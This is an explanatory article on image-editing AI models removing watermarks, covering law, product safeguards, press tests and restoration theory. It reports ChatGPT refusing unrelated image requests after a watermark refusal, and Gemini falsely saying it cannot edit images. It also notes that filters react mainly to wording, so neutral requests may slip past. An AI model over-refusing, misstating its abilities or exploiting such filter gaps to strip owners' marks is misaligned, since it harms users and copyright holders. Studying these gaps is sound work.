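# Unintended watermark removal in image-generation models and developers' attempts to suppress it

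## Watermarks, image-editing models and the meaning of "unintended"

An image-editing model is a machine-learning model that alters a picture according to a written request. A user can ask it to change the background, warm the light or remove a passer-by. Several of these products can also erase watermarks, such as the logo a photographer or stock agency lays over a picture. Developers do not advertise this ability, and some have tried to suppress it. For AI safety researchers, it is a small, everyday example of a model being able to do something its developer apparently did not intend.

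### Visible and invisible watermarks

The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, dates the practice to thirteenth-century Italy, where the wire in a papermaker's mould left thin lines in the damp sheet that were visible against the light. Papermakers used the lines as a trademark. Digital watermarks followed in the early 1990s, when owners of pictures, music and film wanted protection against copying on the growing internet.

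A visible watermark is a logo or text laid over a picture to show who owns it and to discourage unpaid use by spoiling the image. A stock agency, which licenses photographs for a fee, puts its name across the middle of the preview and gives a clean copy to customers who pay. This works as long as removing the mark is more trouble than buying a licence. For a long time, removing it required patient retouching by hand.

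An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. According to Fernandez, film studios use watermarks to trace a leaked film to the copy it came from, and news photographs carry them to identify the agency that supplied the picture. In the 2020s, developers began watermarking the output of AI models. Google's version is SynthID. OpenAI now uses it too, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's safety tests and safeguards. Both companies also attach C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, which travels with the file but is not part of the picture itself.

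### Another person's mark and the tool's own label

AI companies also use visible watermarks, but to identify pictures as AI-generated rather than to show who owns them. Google said in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* that every picture made or edited in its Gemini app carried a visible watermark and a SynthID signal "to clearly show they are AI-generated".

On 14 August 2026 Google made the visible label optional. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of Gemini, had asked users for their biggest complaints, and removing the label was among the ten most popular requests, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). A setting called Media Watermark now turns the label on or off for future images, videos and music. The SynthID signal and the C2PA metadata stay in the file either way, so anyone can still ask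 Gemini or Google Search whether Google's AI made a picture. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* adds that the option does not appear in countries whose law requires a visible mark. Google had not listed those countries, though the help page for its video tool, Flow, already showed the same restriction for India, South Korea and Vietnam.

News about this setting is easy to confuse with news about watermark removal, since the headlines for both mention removing watermarks with Gemini. With the setting off, Gemini never adds its label. Taking an agency's logo off a photograph means altering somebody else's picture, and the model has to make up the part of the scene that the logo covered. One edit can involve both kinds of mark. Users found in 2025 that Gemini 2.0 Flash would remove agencies' marks, and Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0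 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* reported that the model left a small mark of its own in the corner.

### The law on removing a mark

American law calls the information in an owner's watermark "copyright management information". Section 1202 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code defines this to include a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the terms for using it, and identifying numbers or symbols that refer to any of these. The section prohibits intentionally removing or altering such information "without the authority of the copyright owner or the law" if the person also knows that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement or, in a civil case, has reasonable grounds to know it. Someone who removes the logo from a preview to use the photograph on a company website without paying meets both the intent and knowledge requirements,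 while someone who removes it to test the software and then deletes the result probably meets only the intent requirement.

Distributing a copy can be a separate violation if the distributor knows that someone has removed the information without authority and knows, or should know, that infringement will follow. An injured party can seek statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving actual losses. A court may triple the award if the violator offends again within three years of a judgment, and may reduce or waive it if the violator had no reason to think the act was unlawful.

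The British rule is close to this. Section 296ZG of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, added in October 2003, covers anyone who "knowingly and without authority" removes or alters electronic rights management information, and who knows or has reason to believe that this will help or hide an infringement. It sets no fixed sum in damages, but gives claimants the same rights against that person as a copyright owner has against an infringer. Whoever issues the work to the public can claim, as well as the copyright owner or exclusive licensee, so an agency that publishes a photographer's pictures could have its own claim.

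A photographer's name easily fits both definitions. An agency's logo also fits, on a natural reading, if the agency owns the copyright or the mark refers to its terms of use. An invisible mark can qualify too, because both texts also cover numbers or codes that stand for the protected information. Gemini's label fits much less well because it doesn't identify an author or owner.

Neither section expressly covers a company whose software erases a mark at a customer's request, which leaves room for argument over whether the user, the developer or both have "removed" it. The American provision on remedies may be relevant, because it sets damages under section 1201, which concerns breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, per act and per device, product or service, but sets them under section 1202 only per violation.

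Whether a requested removal is legitimate depends on permission. A photographer who has lost the original file and kept only a watermarked copy may lawfully remove the mark, and so may a customer whose licence allows it. Their image and typed request can be identical to those of someone trying to avoid the fee, so a product that declines every such request also turns away people entitled to the result. Developers call this over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one.

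### How a product handles an edit request

Suppose a user uploads a preview photograph with an agency's name across it and types "clean this up". In a typical chat product the request passes through these steps, though the order of the checks varies:

1. The product puts the developer's system instructions in front of the request. These are standing text that steers the model, and the user normally does not see them.
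2. A language model processes the instructions, the request and the picture. It can decline, or it can pass a description of the edit to the image generator.
3. Filters, which are separate programs, check the wording and the uploaded picture, and can stop the job.
4. The image generator produces a new picture, guided by the old one and by the description.
5. A further filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

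Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* warns that ChatGPT can change a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator, most often when the prompt is long, has little description, or comes late in a conversation. ChatGPT could turn "Clean this up" into an instruction to sharpen the photograph or to delete the text across it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) describes three layers of checks. It calls the chat model the "first line of defense", because safety training allowed the model to refuse to start the image generator. Classifiers, programs that sort prompts into allowed and forbidden, came next, and a monitor then checked the finished image against OpenAI's content policies. The design was broadly the same in September 2026. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI lists policy checks by a language model before the request reaches the generator,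 then a monitor that can block the text, the uploaded image or the output.

Checks of this sort depend on a policy, so they allow any edit that the policy doesn't cover. Developers can write rules to protect artists' interests as well as rules against violence or nudity. In 2025, for example, OpenAI added a refusal for requests to imitate the style of a living artist.

Watermark removal is also hard to detect from the finished image alone. A filter can find violent or sexual content there, but a photograph that has lost its logo looks like any other clean photograph. The filter must either compare the output with the upload or check the upload and the request together before the edit is made. OpenAI does include a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" aimed at malicious edits, which could recognise a request to erase an agency's watermark if the policy covered such requests.

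Some products combine the language model and the image generator of steps 2 and 4 in one model. OpenAI's earlier generator, DALL·E 3, was a separate diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by text or another picture. The generator of March 2025 was part of GPT-4o itself and was autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output in sequence, with each piece depending on the pieces before it. GPT-4o therefore uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it can do) to interpret the request and draw the picture. But there was still a hand-over between the two jobs. OpenAI described a "call" to an image generation tool and placed its prompt filter just after that call.

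None of the restraints in the numbered steps changes the weights, except where a refusal comes from the chat model's own safety training. System instructions influence how the language model treats a request, and filters operate outside the models. Other methods change what the model has learned. Refusal training further trains a model to decline certain requests, concept erasure alters the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen kind of content, and data filtering removes material from the training set before training. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A person who runs such a model at home can do so without the company's instructions and filters, but starts with weights already shaped by training.

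### Three senses of "unintended"

Calling watermark removal an unintended ability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In its weakest sense, "unintended" means that watermark removal was not a training goal. This is easy to believe about the main stage of training, but not very informative, because the aim of that stage is so broad that hardly any particular skill is a goal. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had trained on "the joint distribution of online images and text", meaning the overall pattern of which pictures and words occur together online. The model can draw reflections in puddles, for example, without anyone needing to have made that an objective. The claim is more informative about post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour more deliberately. If a developer trained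 a model at that stage to delete unwanted objects or lettering from photographs, watermark removal was either part of what the developer intended or closely related to it.

A much stronger claim is that the training data contained no examples of removal, that is, no marked picture paired with its clean version. If so, the ability is zero-shot, which means that the model performs the task without any dedicated training, and it must have combined other skills to do so. Outsiders can rarely check this for a commercial product. OpenAI describes the training data of its 2026 image models as public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated, which excludes almost nothing. Examples can also get in without anyone choosing them. The same stock photograph may well appear on the web both with and without its mark, and a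 large collection of before-and-after edits may contain some removals by chance. A developer could therefore sincerely deny that removal was a goal and still be wrong to suppose that the training data contained no examples of it.

Finally, "unintended" can mean that the developer did not foresee the ability. The evidence for this is what the developer tested and which rules it wrote before release. The training data can't settle the question, because engineers may predict a skill that no example taught, or overlook one that their own data plainly contained. The answer also depends on when the product was released. A company that released an image editor before anyone had reported the problem may have been surprised. After the public reports about Gemini in 2025, a company releasing a similar product had good reason to expect the ability. Releasing it anyway doesn't necessarily mean the company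 approved of the ability, since it may have judged that good object removal was worth the side effect.

The different senses of "unintended" also call for different remedies. If a developer failed to foresee watermark removal, it needs better tests before release. If the training set contains pairs of watermarked and clean images, the developer can try taking them out. But if a model removes watermarks because it is good at repairing images in general, there may be no such pairs to take out, and any restraint has to block watermark removal without blocking the many other uses of that skill that customers want.

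## Reports from released products, 2025 to 2026

Most public knowledge of watermark removal by general-purpose AI models comes from users' posts and journalists' own tests. The first posts, in March 2025, were about Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. By autumn 2026, British parents were using AI tools to remove watermarks from their children's school photographs, and a law firm was considering a claim against AI companies.

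### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gemini 2.0 Flash was a language model that could also generate images itself. Google gave this feature to a group of "trusted testers" in December 2024. On 12 March 2025 it opened the feature to developers in every region where it offered AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could also use the feature through an API, which lets other companies' programs call the model. AI Studio was free and needed only an ordinary Google account, so in practice people who weren't developers could use the feature too.

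In the announcement, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation* (2025), Kampf and Brichtova wrote that the model could illustrate a story while keeping the characters consistent, edit a picture over many turns of conversation, draw on general knowledge to illustrate something like a recipe, and write long passages of legible text into a picture. They did not mention watermarks. They asked developers for feedback that would help Google finish a "production-ready version".

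Three days later an X user called Deedy described the model as "really awesome at removing watermarks in images". On 16 March another user, Tanay Jaipuria, also demonstrated this and joked that the model replaced the watermark with a subtle one of its own. PetaPixel's *Google’s New AI-Powered Editing Photo Tool Will Remove Watermarks* reproduced both posts and added that the model could remove complex watermarks such as those of Getty Images and Shutterstock, two large stock agencies. Reddit users posted similar examples, TechCrunch covered the story, and other technology sites followed within days.

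Software for removing watermarks was already easy to find. PetaPixel mentioned the website Watermark Remover.io, and Gizmodo's *Google’s New AI Model Can Remove Watermarks From Images* pointed to the object-removal tools in Adobe's photo editors and to Apple's "Clean up" feature. The novelty was a free, general-purpose model that could remove a watermark in response to a typed sentence and fill the space with a plausible scene.

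A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that using the company's generative tools to infringe copyright violated its terms of service. The spokesperson added that Google was "monitoring closely and listening for developer feedback", as it did with all experimental releases. PetaPixel also carried the statement, and a spokesperson gave almost the same one to Xataka On, a technology site that had run its own tests. Google placed the responsibility on users and did not promise to block requests to remove watermarks, or say whether it had expected the model to have this ability.

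TechRadar's *Worryingly, Google Gemini’s new AI image generation features* said that watermark removal was "clearly not the purpose" of the model. Few would dispute this, but it is a journalist's inference from the outside. It also covers only the weakest sense of "unintended", that removal was not a goal, and leaves open whether Google foresaw the ability. The trusted testers had used the feature for three months before the public release, and one of them may have come across watermark removal in that time, but users' posts from March can't show whether anyone did.

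### Where removal worked and where it failed

A TechRadar writer uploaded a watermarked picture to AI Studio and easily removed the watermark. The result was slightly degraded and had Gemini's star logo in the bottom left corner, but the writer worried mainly about how good it was.

Xataka On's writer tried twice to remove a watermark with the model and succeeded once. In the first test, the writer added a watermark to a picture of a girl and asked the model to remove it. The model left the watermark but changed the girl's face and deleted a small pink ice cream cone from the bottom right corner. In a later test, the writer cropped a watermarked picture before uploading it, and the model removed the watermark along with the girl's bracelets and pendant. Cropping may have helped, but two attempts are too few to tell.

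The model made similar unwanted changes in other kinds of edits. When the same writer asked for blonde hair, it also changed the face. It seems to have redrawn the whole picture each time, whereas a human retoucher would have patched only the covered part. This makes successful watermark removal harder to define. Someone who wants a stock photograph of an office for a slide may not care if a pot plant changes shape, but a parent who wants a portrait of a particular child will care a great deal about the face. A test that checks only whether the mark is gone would score both results the same.

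Tom's Hardware's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks* describes a different sort of failure. Its writer tried the same pictures that had worked for the Reddit users, and Gemini replied, "Unfortunately, I cannot directly edit images." This was not true of the model in general, since the writer found that conversational editing worked as intended in AI Studio and got it to produce a picture of a celebrity. The reply is little evidence of how well the model can remove watermarks, because it never attempted the edit.

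The model may have answered the same request differently from one run to the next, Google may have added a restriction after the Reddit posts, or the writer may have had a setting wrong. Sherrer (2025) reports in *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos* that users had to select "Images and text" as the output format, rather than text alone. An outside observer cannot tell a learned refusal from a wrong answer about the model's own tools.

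Android Authority's *Gemini's image generator seems to excel at removing watermarks* (2025) reported that the model had difficulty with semi-transparent marks and with marks that covered most of the picture, and Sherrer reported the same a day later. A semi-transparent mark blends with the picture under it, and a very large one leaves little clean picture to work from. Both articles may be repeating one observation, because Android Authority credited TechCrunch for its story and Sherrer quoted Google's statement to TechCrunch. The reported difficulty also seems inconsistent with the posts about Getty and Shutterstock, because stock agencies often use translucent marks. The reports and the posts could both be true, since Sherrer wrote only that the model "sometimes struggles" to remove such marks completely.

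These reports don't establish a success rate. People post their most impressive results and rarely mention earlier failed attempts, and journalists checking a story try only a handful of pictures. Nobody in March 2025 tested a fixed set of watermarked photographs several times each and counted the successes. One picture with the watermark gone and a believable scene in its place is enough to show that the ability exists, and TechRadar and Xataka On each got something close to that in their own tests.

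### Products that refused in March 2025

According to TechRadar, Google's Gemini app and website, unlike AI Studio, sent image requests to Imagen 3, a separate image generator that would not remove watermarks. Android Authority instead wrote that Gemini 2.0 Flash itself relied on Imagen 3. Google's announcement supports TechRadar's account, since Kampf and Brichtova wrote of "native" image output and of text and pictures from "just a single model".

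Gemini could apparently refuse to remove a watermark in the app and, at the same time, remove it in AI Studio. TechRadar attributed this difference to missing guardrails in AI Studio. That may well be right, but the two products also used different image generators, and the app's generator, Imagen 3, may have been less able to edit uploaded pictures.

Journalists also contrasted Google with its competitors. Sherrer wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not allow watermark removal, Android Authority said that Claude had guardrails against it, and PetaPixel said that ChatGPT would refuse. A refusal from either company's chat model was evidence of how the model treated the request, but almost none of whether an image generator could have carried it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could take in a picture but could not generate an edited photograph. When these articles came out,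 ChatGPT still made its pictures with DALL·E 3, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's built-in image generator until 25 March.

If other companies' chat models and Google's own app already refused to remove watermarks, that suggests Google could have foreseen that people would ask, though it could still have been surprised by how well the new model did it. But a chat model with general training on copyright might refuse even if nobody at the company had written a rule about watermarks.

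### Later versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

Google and OpenAI have both replaced their image models since then, and there is little evidence on how the newer ones respond. The most careful observations come from *The Violation State* (January 2026), for which researchers ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT's web interface, which was then using GPT-5.1. They began 30 of them by asking ChatGPT to remove a watermark from an uploaded copyrighted photograph. The other 10 were controls, with no upload and nothing likely to trigger a safety check.

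ChatGPT refused to remove the mark. It then refused requests for new pictures unrelated to the photograph, although it still carried out text-only tasks. The controls had no such refusals. The researchers were studying this spill-over, a form of over-refusal, rather than how reliably ChatGPT blocks watermark removal. Their work does show that around the turn of the year ChatGPT would refuse a plain request to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photograph. It does not cover vaguer wording or users who say the photograph is their own.

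A less reliable source suggests the opposite. Tonfotos' *How to remove a watermark from a photo*, an undated guide on a photo-software company's blog, has the only side-by-side trial of ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. ChatGPT removed the watermark well, but only after some extra effort. Gemini declined to reproduce the photograph without the watermark, saying it had no such function, and offered a similar picture instead. Grok returned a seriously distorted photograph.

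If that trial is accurate, Google and OpenAI had swapped positions since March 2025. There is slight reason to doubt it, because a company that sells photo software has some reason to make general chatbots look awkward, and the trial appears to rest on very few attempts. It also gives no date or model versions, so ChatGPT's success could have come before or after the refusals in *The Violation State*. Gemini's reply resembles the one Tom's Hardware got from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and again it could be either a polite refusal or a false statement about what the product can do.

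Recent figures on refusals concern harms other than watermark removal. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (November 2026) tested image-editing systems with safe and unsafe pictures and with requests of different intent. Gemini blocked 87.1% of the requests with a harmful purpose and the GPT system blocked 81.6%, while two versions of Alibaba's Qwen models explicitly refused almost none. Gemini and GPT also blocked 14.0% and 11.5%, respectively, of benign edits to harmless pictures on sensitive themes such as violence.

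When the wording was neutral and only the picture was unsafe, the GPT system blocked just 22.4% of edits, and the researchers concluded that the safeguards respond mainly to text. This result is more relevant to watermark removal than Gemini's 87.1%, which is not the chance that Gemini refuses to remove a watermark. "Remove the Getty watermark" names the watermark, but "Clean this up", sent with a marked preview, is neutral, and the only clue is in the picture. If the same pattern holds for watermarks, a product could refuse the first request and carry out the second, and two honest testers could report opposite results for the same product. Nobody seems to have checked this for watermarks.

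Apart from Tonfotos' distorted photograph, there are few reports of Grok removing watermarks. Grok is relevant mainly because of an "Edit Image" button that the social network X introduced in December 2025. The button let users type a change to somebody else's picture and have Grok make it within seconds. In the example that Elon Musk shared, a user added two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the feature was on by default with no way to opt out, and that many photographers and artists had discussed deleting their work from the site. PiunikaWeb (2025) added that people received no notice when somebody edited their picture.

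The button meant that users no longer had to save a photograph and upload it to a separate tool. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok had since begun to require a paid subscription for image editing on X, and Social Media Today described a later setting that lets people stop Grok from altering a picture they post. The paywall was a response to sexualised images of women and children and was unrelated to watermarks.

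It is unclear which products comply today, and there does not appear to be a dated, side-by-side test of those on sale in late 2026. ChatGPT refused in one set of conversations and complied in another trial, while Gemini's consumer app refused in both reports that cover it. Google's written position has hardly changed. Its help page, *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, tells users not to violate other people's copyright and reminds them that they have agreed to the terms of service, much as a Google spokesperson did in March 2025.

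### The dispute over school photographs

School photographers sell in the same way as stock agencies. They show families a watermarked proof of their child's portrait and earn their money when the family orders prints. Evans (2026), in *Say cheap*, puts the average spend on a single British school photograph at £25, rising to as much as £100 or more with extra copies for relatives or with the picture on a keyring or in a snow globe.

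In autumn 2026 *The Times* reported that parents were using AI to remove the watermarks from these proofs and print the pictures without paying. One mother told the newspaper she had done so because she had "not been able to afford the cost of school photos", and urged other parents to do the same. By late October the education press was covering the dispute as a question of child safety as well as copyright. In *What are the risks of AI photo apps?*, Salaam (2026) urged schools to warn families about the safeguarding risks of putting children's pictures through such apps.

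The mother's remarks reappear in Steve Murray's *AI is normalising the theft of school photos* (2026), an opinion piece in the newspaper Schools Week. Murray is head of intellectual property and technical disputes at HCR Law, a law firm that is considering a class action against AI platforms over the unauthorised alteration of copyrighted works. He therefore has a professional interest in presenting the practice as widespread and the platforms as responsible. His basic legal point, that the appointed photographer owns the copyright in the portrait and the child's parent does not, doesn't depend on that interest. Murray also says that few photographers have the time to track down individual families, which helps explain why a lawyer would pursue the platforms instead.

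Evans quotes the Association of Photographers, a British industry group, as saying that nearly 60% of school photographers have lost commissioned work to AI and that more than two-thirds have experienced copyright infringement. Neither figure counts watermark removals. The lost work can include sittings that parents never ordered, and infringement includes older practices such as scanning a print or taking a screenshot of a proof.

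Coverage from the United States shows how easily the two kinds of loss can be confused. *Parents Are AI-Generating Pictures of Their Kids* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on *Fast Company* reporting about parents who photograph their children against a plain wall and ask ChatGPT to make the result look like a school picture, which saves them $25 to $60 per child. The photographer loses a sale, but these parents remove no watermark and copy no photographer's portrait. Other parents in the same report used AI to remove watermarks from scans of sample photographs.

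Prada (2026), in *Parents Are Using AI to Fake Their Kids' School Photos*, warned that the second group could face fines of $750 to $150,000. These figures match the range of damages US law sets for copyright infringement. Removing a watermark has a separate range. Businesses that sell photographs online have noticed the same behaviour. Kovacevic, the chief executive of a photo-sales platform, writes in *How PhotoDay Protects Your Images* of "significant concern" among photographers about customers who use AI to remove watermarks or reassemble images. Kovacevic gains from that concern because the platform advertises its protective features, but the platform is also well placed to hear about it.

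These accounts make it very likely that ordinary people with no interest in testing AI models now use AI to remove watermarks. They are much weaker evidence of what general-purpose models can do, because none of them names the tool used for the removal. The American stories mention ChatGPT as the tool used to make imitation portraits. The parents who removed the watermarks may have used ChatGPT, Gemini, or one of the many dedicated apps that advertise watermark removal, in which case the ability was intended. A court hearing the kind of claim that HCR Law has in mind would need to know which tool was used.

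## Theory: why learning to restore and edit pictures includes removing watermarks

Watermark removal is one case of an older problem in image processing, recovering a picture from a damaged copy. Damage includes noise, haze, window reflections and lettering across a photograph. A model that can repair many kinds of damage can already do most of what watermark removal requires. A faint logo is easier to remove than a solid one because it leaves most of the picture information beneath it in place, while a solid logo leaves none.

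### What a watermark does to a pixel

Most stock agencies lay a translucent mark over the photograph. Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, describe the result with a formula that applies to every pixel:

J = aW + (1 − a)I

Here J is the brightness of a pixel in the watermarked picture, I is its brightness in the original, and W is the brightness of the mark. The mark's opacity at that pixel, a, runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). In a colour picture the formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

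Suppose the original pixel has a brightness of 100, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the agency lays white lettering over it at 40% opacity. Then J = 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 100 = 162. Anyone who knows W and a can run the formula backwards:

I = (J − aW) / (1 − a)

This gives (162 − 102) / 0.6 = 100, the original brightness. Someone who guesses an opacity of 0.5 gets (162 − 127.5) / 0.5 = 69 instead. The pixels just outside the letters still have a brightness of about 100, so the lettering remains visible, but dark instead of white.

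Dekel and colleagues found that even an error of two brightness levels in the estimated watermark could leave visible traces. Because the recovery divides by 1 − a, such errors grow with opacity. An error of two levels in W shifts the recovered pixel by 1.3 levels at 40% opacity and by 18 levels at 90%.

Under a nearly solid mark, the formula can't recover the original exactly even when W and a are known perfectly, because ordinary image files store brightness in whole numbers. An original pixel of 100 under white lettering at 90% opacity becomes 239.5. The file stores this as 239 or 240, from which the formula gives 95 or 105. At full opacity, J equals W whatever the original was, so the original can't be recovered from J at all.

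In practice the software isn't given W or a, so it has one equation with three unknowns for each pixel. A colour picture has three equations and seven unknowns per pixel: three colour values for the original, three for the mark, and the opacity.

### Estimating a mark from many pictures

Dekel and colleagues at Google got round this by using many pictures at once. An agency puts the same mark on all its previews, so the mark's four unknowns at each pixel stay the same, while each extra picture adds three equations and three new unknowns. A hundred pictures give 300 equations for 304 unknowns, and general assumptions about what photographs look like can make up for the four missing equations.

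The method works much like averaging. Across a few hundred photographs, the edges in the pictures fall in different places and largely cancel out, but the watermark's edges remain because they are always in the same place. Dekel and Rubinstein (2017), in *Making Visible Watermarks More Effective*, explain that the watermark becomes the signal and the photographs become the noise. The software uses this rough estimate of the watermark to work out its colour, its opacity and the clean pictures together. It can then remove the watermark from any other picture that carries it.

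A few hundred pictures were enough for a good estimate. The researchers tried the method on previews from four stock sites, whose marks had estimated opacities between 17% and 45%. They also added marks to their own photographs so that they could compare the results with the originals. They measured the match using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel. Every extra 10 decibels (dB) means a squared error ten times smaller. The method scored 36.2 dB on one mark, which corresponds to a typical error of about four brightness levels, and 32.7 dB on the other. An older technique that separated mark from background in one picture at a time scored only 15.7 and 21.4 dB, even though the researchers gave it the true opacity.

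Moving the mark or slightly varying its opacity did little to stop the method. Randomly warping the mark by up to a pixel worked better, because the software then had to estimate a different distortion for each picture, and its errors left visible traces.

Someone who uploads a single preview to Gemini or ChatGPT doesn't give the model a collection to compare. The model may have done something similar during training, if it was trained on thousands of previews from the same agency and learned what that agency's mark looks like. The 2017 experiments do not test this conjecture.

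The work also bears on what Google could foresee. Dekel and Rubinstein presented their finding as a vulnerability that the stock-photo industry needed to know about. People at Google therefore knew, almost eight years before users found Gemini 2.0 Flash removing watermarks, that software could strip agencies' marks automatically. But they also wrote that telling the mark from the picture automatically was "extremely difficult" with only one image, so Dekel and Rubinstein's work hardly predicted a chatbot that could do it on request.

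### Learning to remove text without clean pictures

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise2Noise* that a network can learn to remove lettering without being shown the clean pictures. In ordinary training for restoration, the network receives a damaged picture and has to produce the clean one. Lehtinen and colleagues instead trained the network to turn one damaged copy of a picture into another damaged copy of the same picture.

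In their text experiment, each copy had random strings of letters in random places, sizes and colours. The network could not use the letters on one copy to predict those on the other, so its best answer at each point was whatever usually appeared there, which was the photograph. The lettering covered between none and about half of the pixels during training, and about a quarter in the test. The network learned to remove the text without receiving a clean picture.

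The best answer depends on how training scores errors. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 100, and it shows 100 in 75% of the copies and white lettering, at 255, in the rest. If training penalises the square of the error, the best answer is the mean, 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 255 = 138.75, which would leave a pale smear over the photograph. If it penalises the absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 100. An answer of 100 is off by 38.75 on average, compared with about 58 for an answer of 138.75. Lehtinen and colleagues used the absolute error in the text experiment for this reason.

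The median is correct only if the photograph shows through in more than half of the copies. If white lettering covered this pixel in 60% of them, the median would be 255 and the network would learn to paint the lettering in. In the researchers' related test, which replaced pixels with random colours, absolute error worked well until about half the pixels were replaced, after which the results quickly drifted towards grey. A third scoring rule, which favours the most common value, still showed little bias with 90% of the pixels replaced.

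Training without clean pictures made little difference. On photographs with ordinary random noise, networks trained with noisy targets averaged 31.61 dB, against 31.63 dB with clean ones. When half of the pixels were missing, the networks trained without clean targets did slightly better, at 32.02 dB against 31.85 dB.

This complicates the claim that watermark removal is zero-shot. A developer could search its training data for marked pictures paired with clean versions, find none, and still have material that teaches removal. Two copies of one photograph with different marks might be enough, for instance if a photographer sells it through two agencies. But if both copies carry the same logo in the same place, the network does best by copying the logo, so it learns to keep watermarks.

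In *Noise2Noise*, the researchers put text on the pictures so that the network would learn to remove it. The paper therefore doesn't show that the ability appears by itself.

### Three skills that combine into removal

To remove a watermark when a user asks, a general-purpose model has to find the mark, interpret the request, and fill in the area it covered. The model can learn each of these skills from tasks unrelated to watermarks.

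Watermarks can be hard to locate. *WMFormer++* (2023), which presents a watermark-removal network, includes a picture in which other networks mistook a shop's name for the watermark. A network that makes this mistake then repairs the wrong part of the picture. *Visible Watermark Removal via Self-calibrated Localization and Background Refinement* (2021) also found that an inaccurate outline of the mark interferes with rebuilding the background.

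People can easily tell a watermark from a sign in the scene. A shop sign follows the angle of the wall and is lit like the bricks around it, whereas a watermark lies flat across everything in the picture. It also helps to know that Shutterstock is a stock photo agency, so the name is unlikely to belong to a shop. A network trained only on watermarked pictures has few opportunities to learn such facts, but a model trained on a large part of the internet's pictures and text has many.

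A model needs no special skill to understand a request to remove a watermark, because "remove this" is one of the most common requests people make of image editors. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested one of Google's image models on 14 kinds of restoration, enhancement and fusion, using 40 sets of pictures and simple typed requests. For noisy photographs, the request was to remove the noise and keep everything else unchanged. Replacing "noise" with "watermark" turns this into a request for watermark removal. A model that removes haze, rain and reflections on request would need some extra training or instruction to make watermarks an exception.

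Zuo and colleagues call their tests zero-shot because they gave the model no further training, but Google may already have trained it on some of these tasks.

Filling in the area a watermark covers is inpainting. In *Removing Interference and Recovering Content Imaginatively for Visible Watermark Removal*, Leng, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested LaMa, an inpainting network they had not trained on their watermarked pictures. They gave it the exact outline of each mark and had it fill in the area inside. It scored 37.0 dB on a set of pictures with fairly opaque marks and 32.1 dB on a second set with marks of all strengths. LaMa could not have found the marks by itself, but given their outlines, its general inpainting skill was enough to remove them.

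*Bridging Knowledge Gap Between Image Inpainting and Large-Area Visible Watermark Removal* (2025) describes a watermark remover made by adapting an existing inpainting model. Fernandez removed a visible watermark in less than ten seconds with Adobe Firefly, a general image tool.

These tools need someone to show them what to remove. Leng and colleagues gave LaMa the watermark's outline, and a person retouching a photograph selects the logo by hand. A model like Gemini 2.0 Flash can interpret a picture, follow a written instruction and repaint a region, so it can locate the watermark itself.

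### Why the result is plausible but may not be the original

A little probability theory helps to explain what such a model produces. Given a watermarked picture J, the chance that the original was some particular picture I follows Bayes' rule:

p(I | J) ∝ p(J | I) × p(I)

The last term, p(I), is how common a picture like I is in general, which is what a generative model learns from its training pictures. The term before it, p(J | I), is how likely it is that adding a watermark to I would give J. With a faint mark whose colour and opacity are known, p(J | I) rules out nearly everything except the true original. With a solid mark, every possible filling of the covered area fits equally well, so the model can only choose between them using p(I), that is, by what usually appears in such a place.

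Suppose a solid logo hides part of a building, and a hidden pixel is equally likely to be dark brick with a brightness of 60 or a pale window with a brightness of 200. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 130, which matches neither. Lehtinen and colleagues describe the same effect in networks that enlarge small pictures, whose output is blurred because it averages all the plausible versions. A generative model instead produces a sharp image of either the brick or the window.

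The sharp version looks better but scores worse. The blurred answer is always off by 70, which is a squared error of 4,900. The generative model is right half the time and off by 140 the other half, so its squared error averages 9,800. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 dB, so a model can score worse simply because it produces one possible answer instead of the average.

Real models make this kind of mistake. In Leng and colleagues' tests, LaMa painted extra windows on a red building. When Zuo and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana Pro to sharpen a blurred photograph containing the words "GE CANADA", it wrote "OE CANADA".

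In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) tested a newer Google model with 12 differently worded requests on 35 damaged pictures. They counted serious failures, meaning results with inserted objects, badly distorted shapes or a changed meaning. Requests that only asked for a better picture produced an average of two failures per 35 pictures. Requests that also told the model to preserve the original content produced an average of 0.5, or roughly one in 70 pictures. Repeated runs on the same picture could also differ in colour, scale and structure.

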